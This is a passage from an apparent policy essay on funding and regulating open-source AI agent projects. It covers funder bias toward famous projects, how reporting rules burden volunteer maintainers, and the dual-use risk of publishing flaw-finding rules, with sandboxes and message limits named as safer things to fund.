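Funders may choose badly because they usually know less about a project than its users do and tend to notice famous ones. GitHub invited OpenClaw because it was the fastest-growing project on the site, which is weak evidence of where money was scarcest. Funders may also reward whatever is easy to count, such as code changes. Paying in stages, as GitHub does, limits the money lost on a bad choice, and having several independent funders lets one support what the others overlook. Neither measure helps much if all the funders are technology companies with similar interests, which is a good reason for governments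 and charities to fund protections for people who don't run agents.

Rules can drive volunteers away. Someone who shares a skill for free may delete it rather than fill in a security form, and a company with 24 hours to report an attack may send urgent questions to an unpaid maintainer. The European reporting duty partly avoids this problem by applying to manufacturers and stewards instead of hobbyists. Similarly, a registry could set stricter requirements for skills that can move money or send messages than for those that look up the weather, and a grant could pay maintainers who have to answer companies' questions.

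Defensive tools can also help attackers. The Drupal engineers' rules for finding flaws would work just as well for an attacker planning to break into a website. Defenders can reduce the danger by running such rules and fixing the flaws they find before publishing the rules. The Drupal team also kept its archive of security emails on its own computers. These precautions protect only the software that defenders know about. An attacker can still run the published rules on a small company's private code, which the company may never have checked. Sandboxes and message limits carry much less of this risk, so a funder who can't tell whether a flaw-finding tool would help defenders or attackers more can pay for those first.
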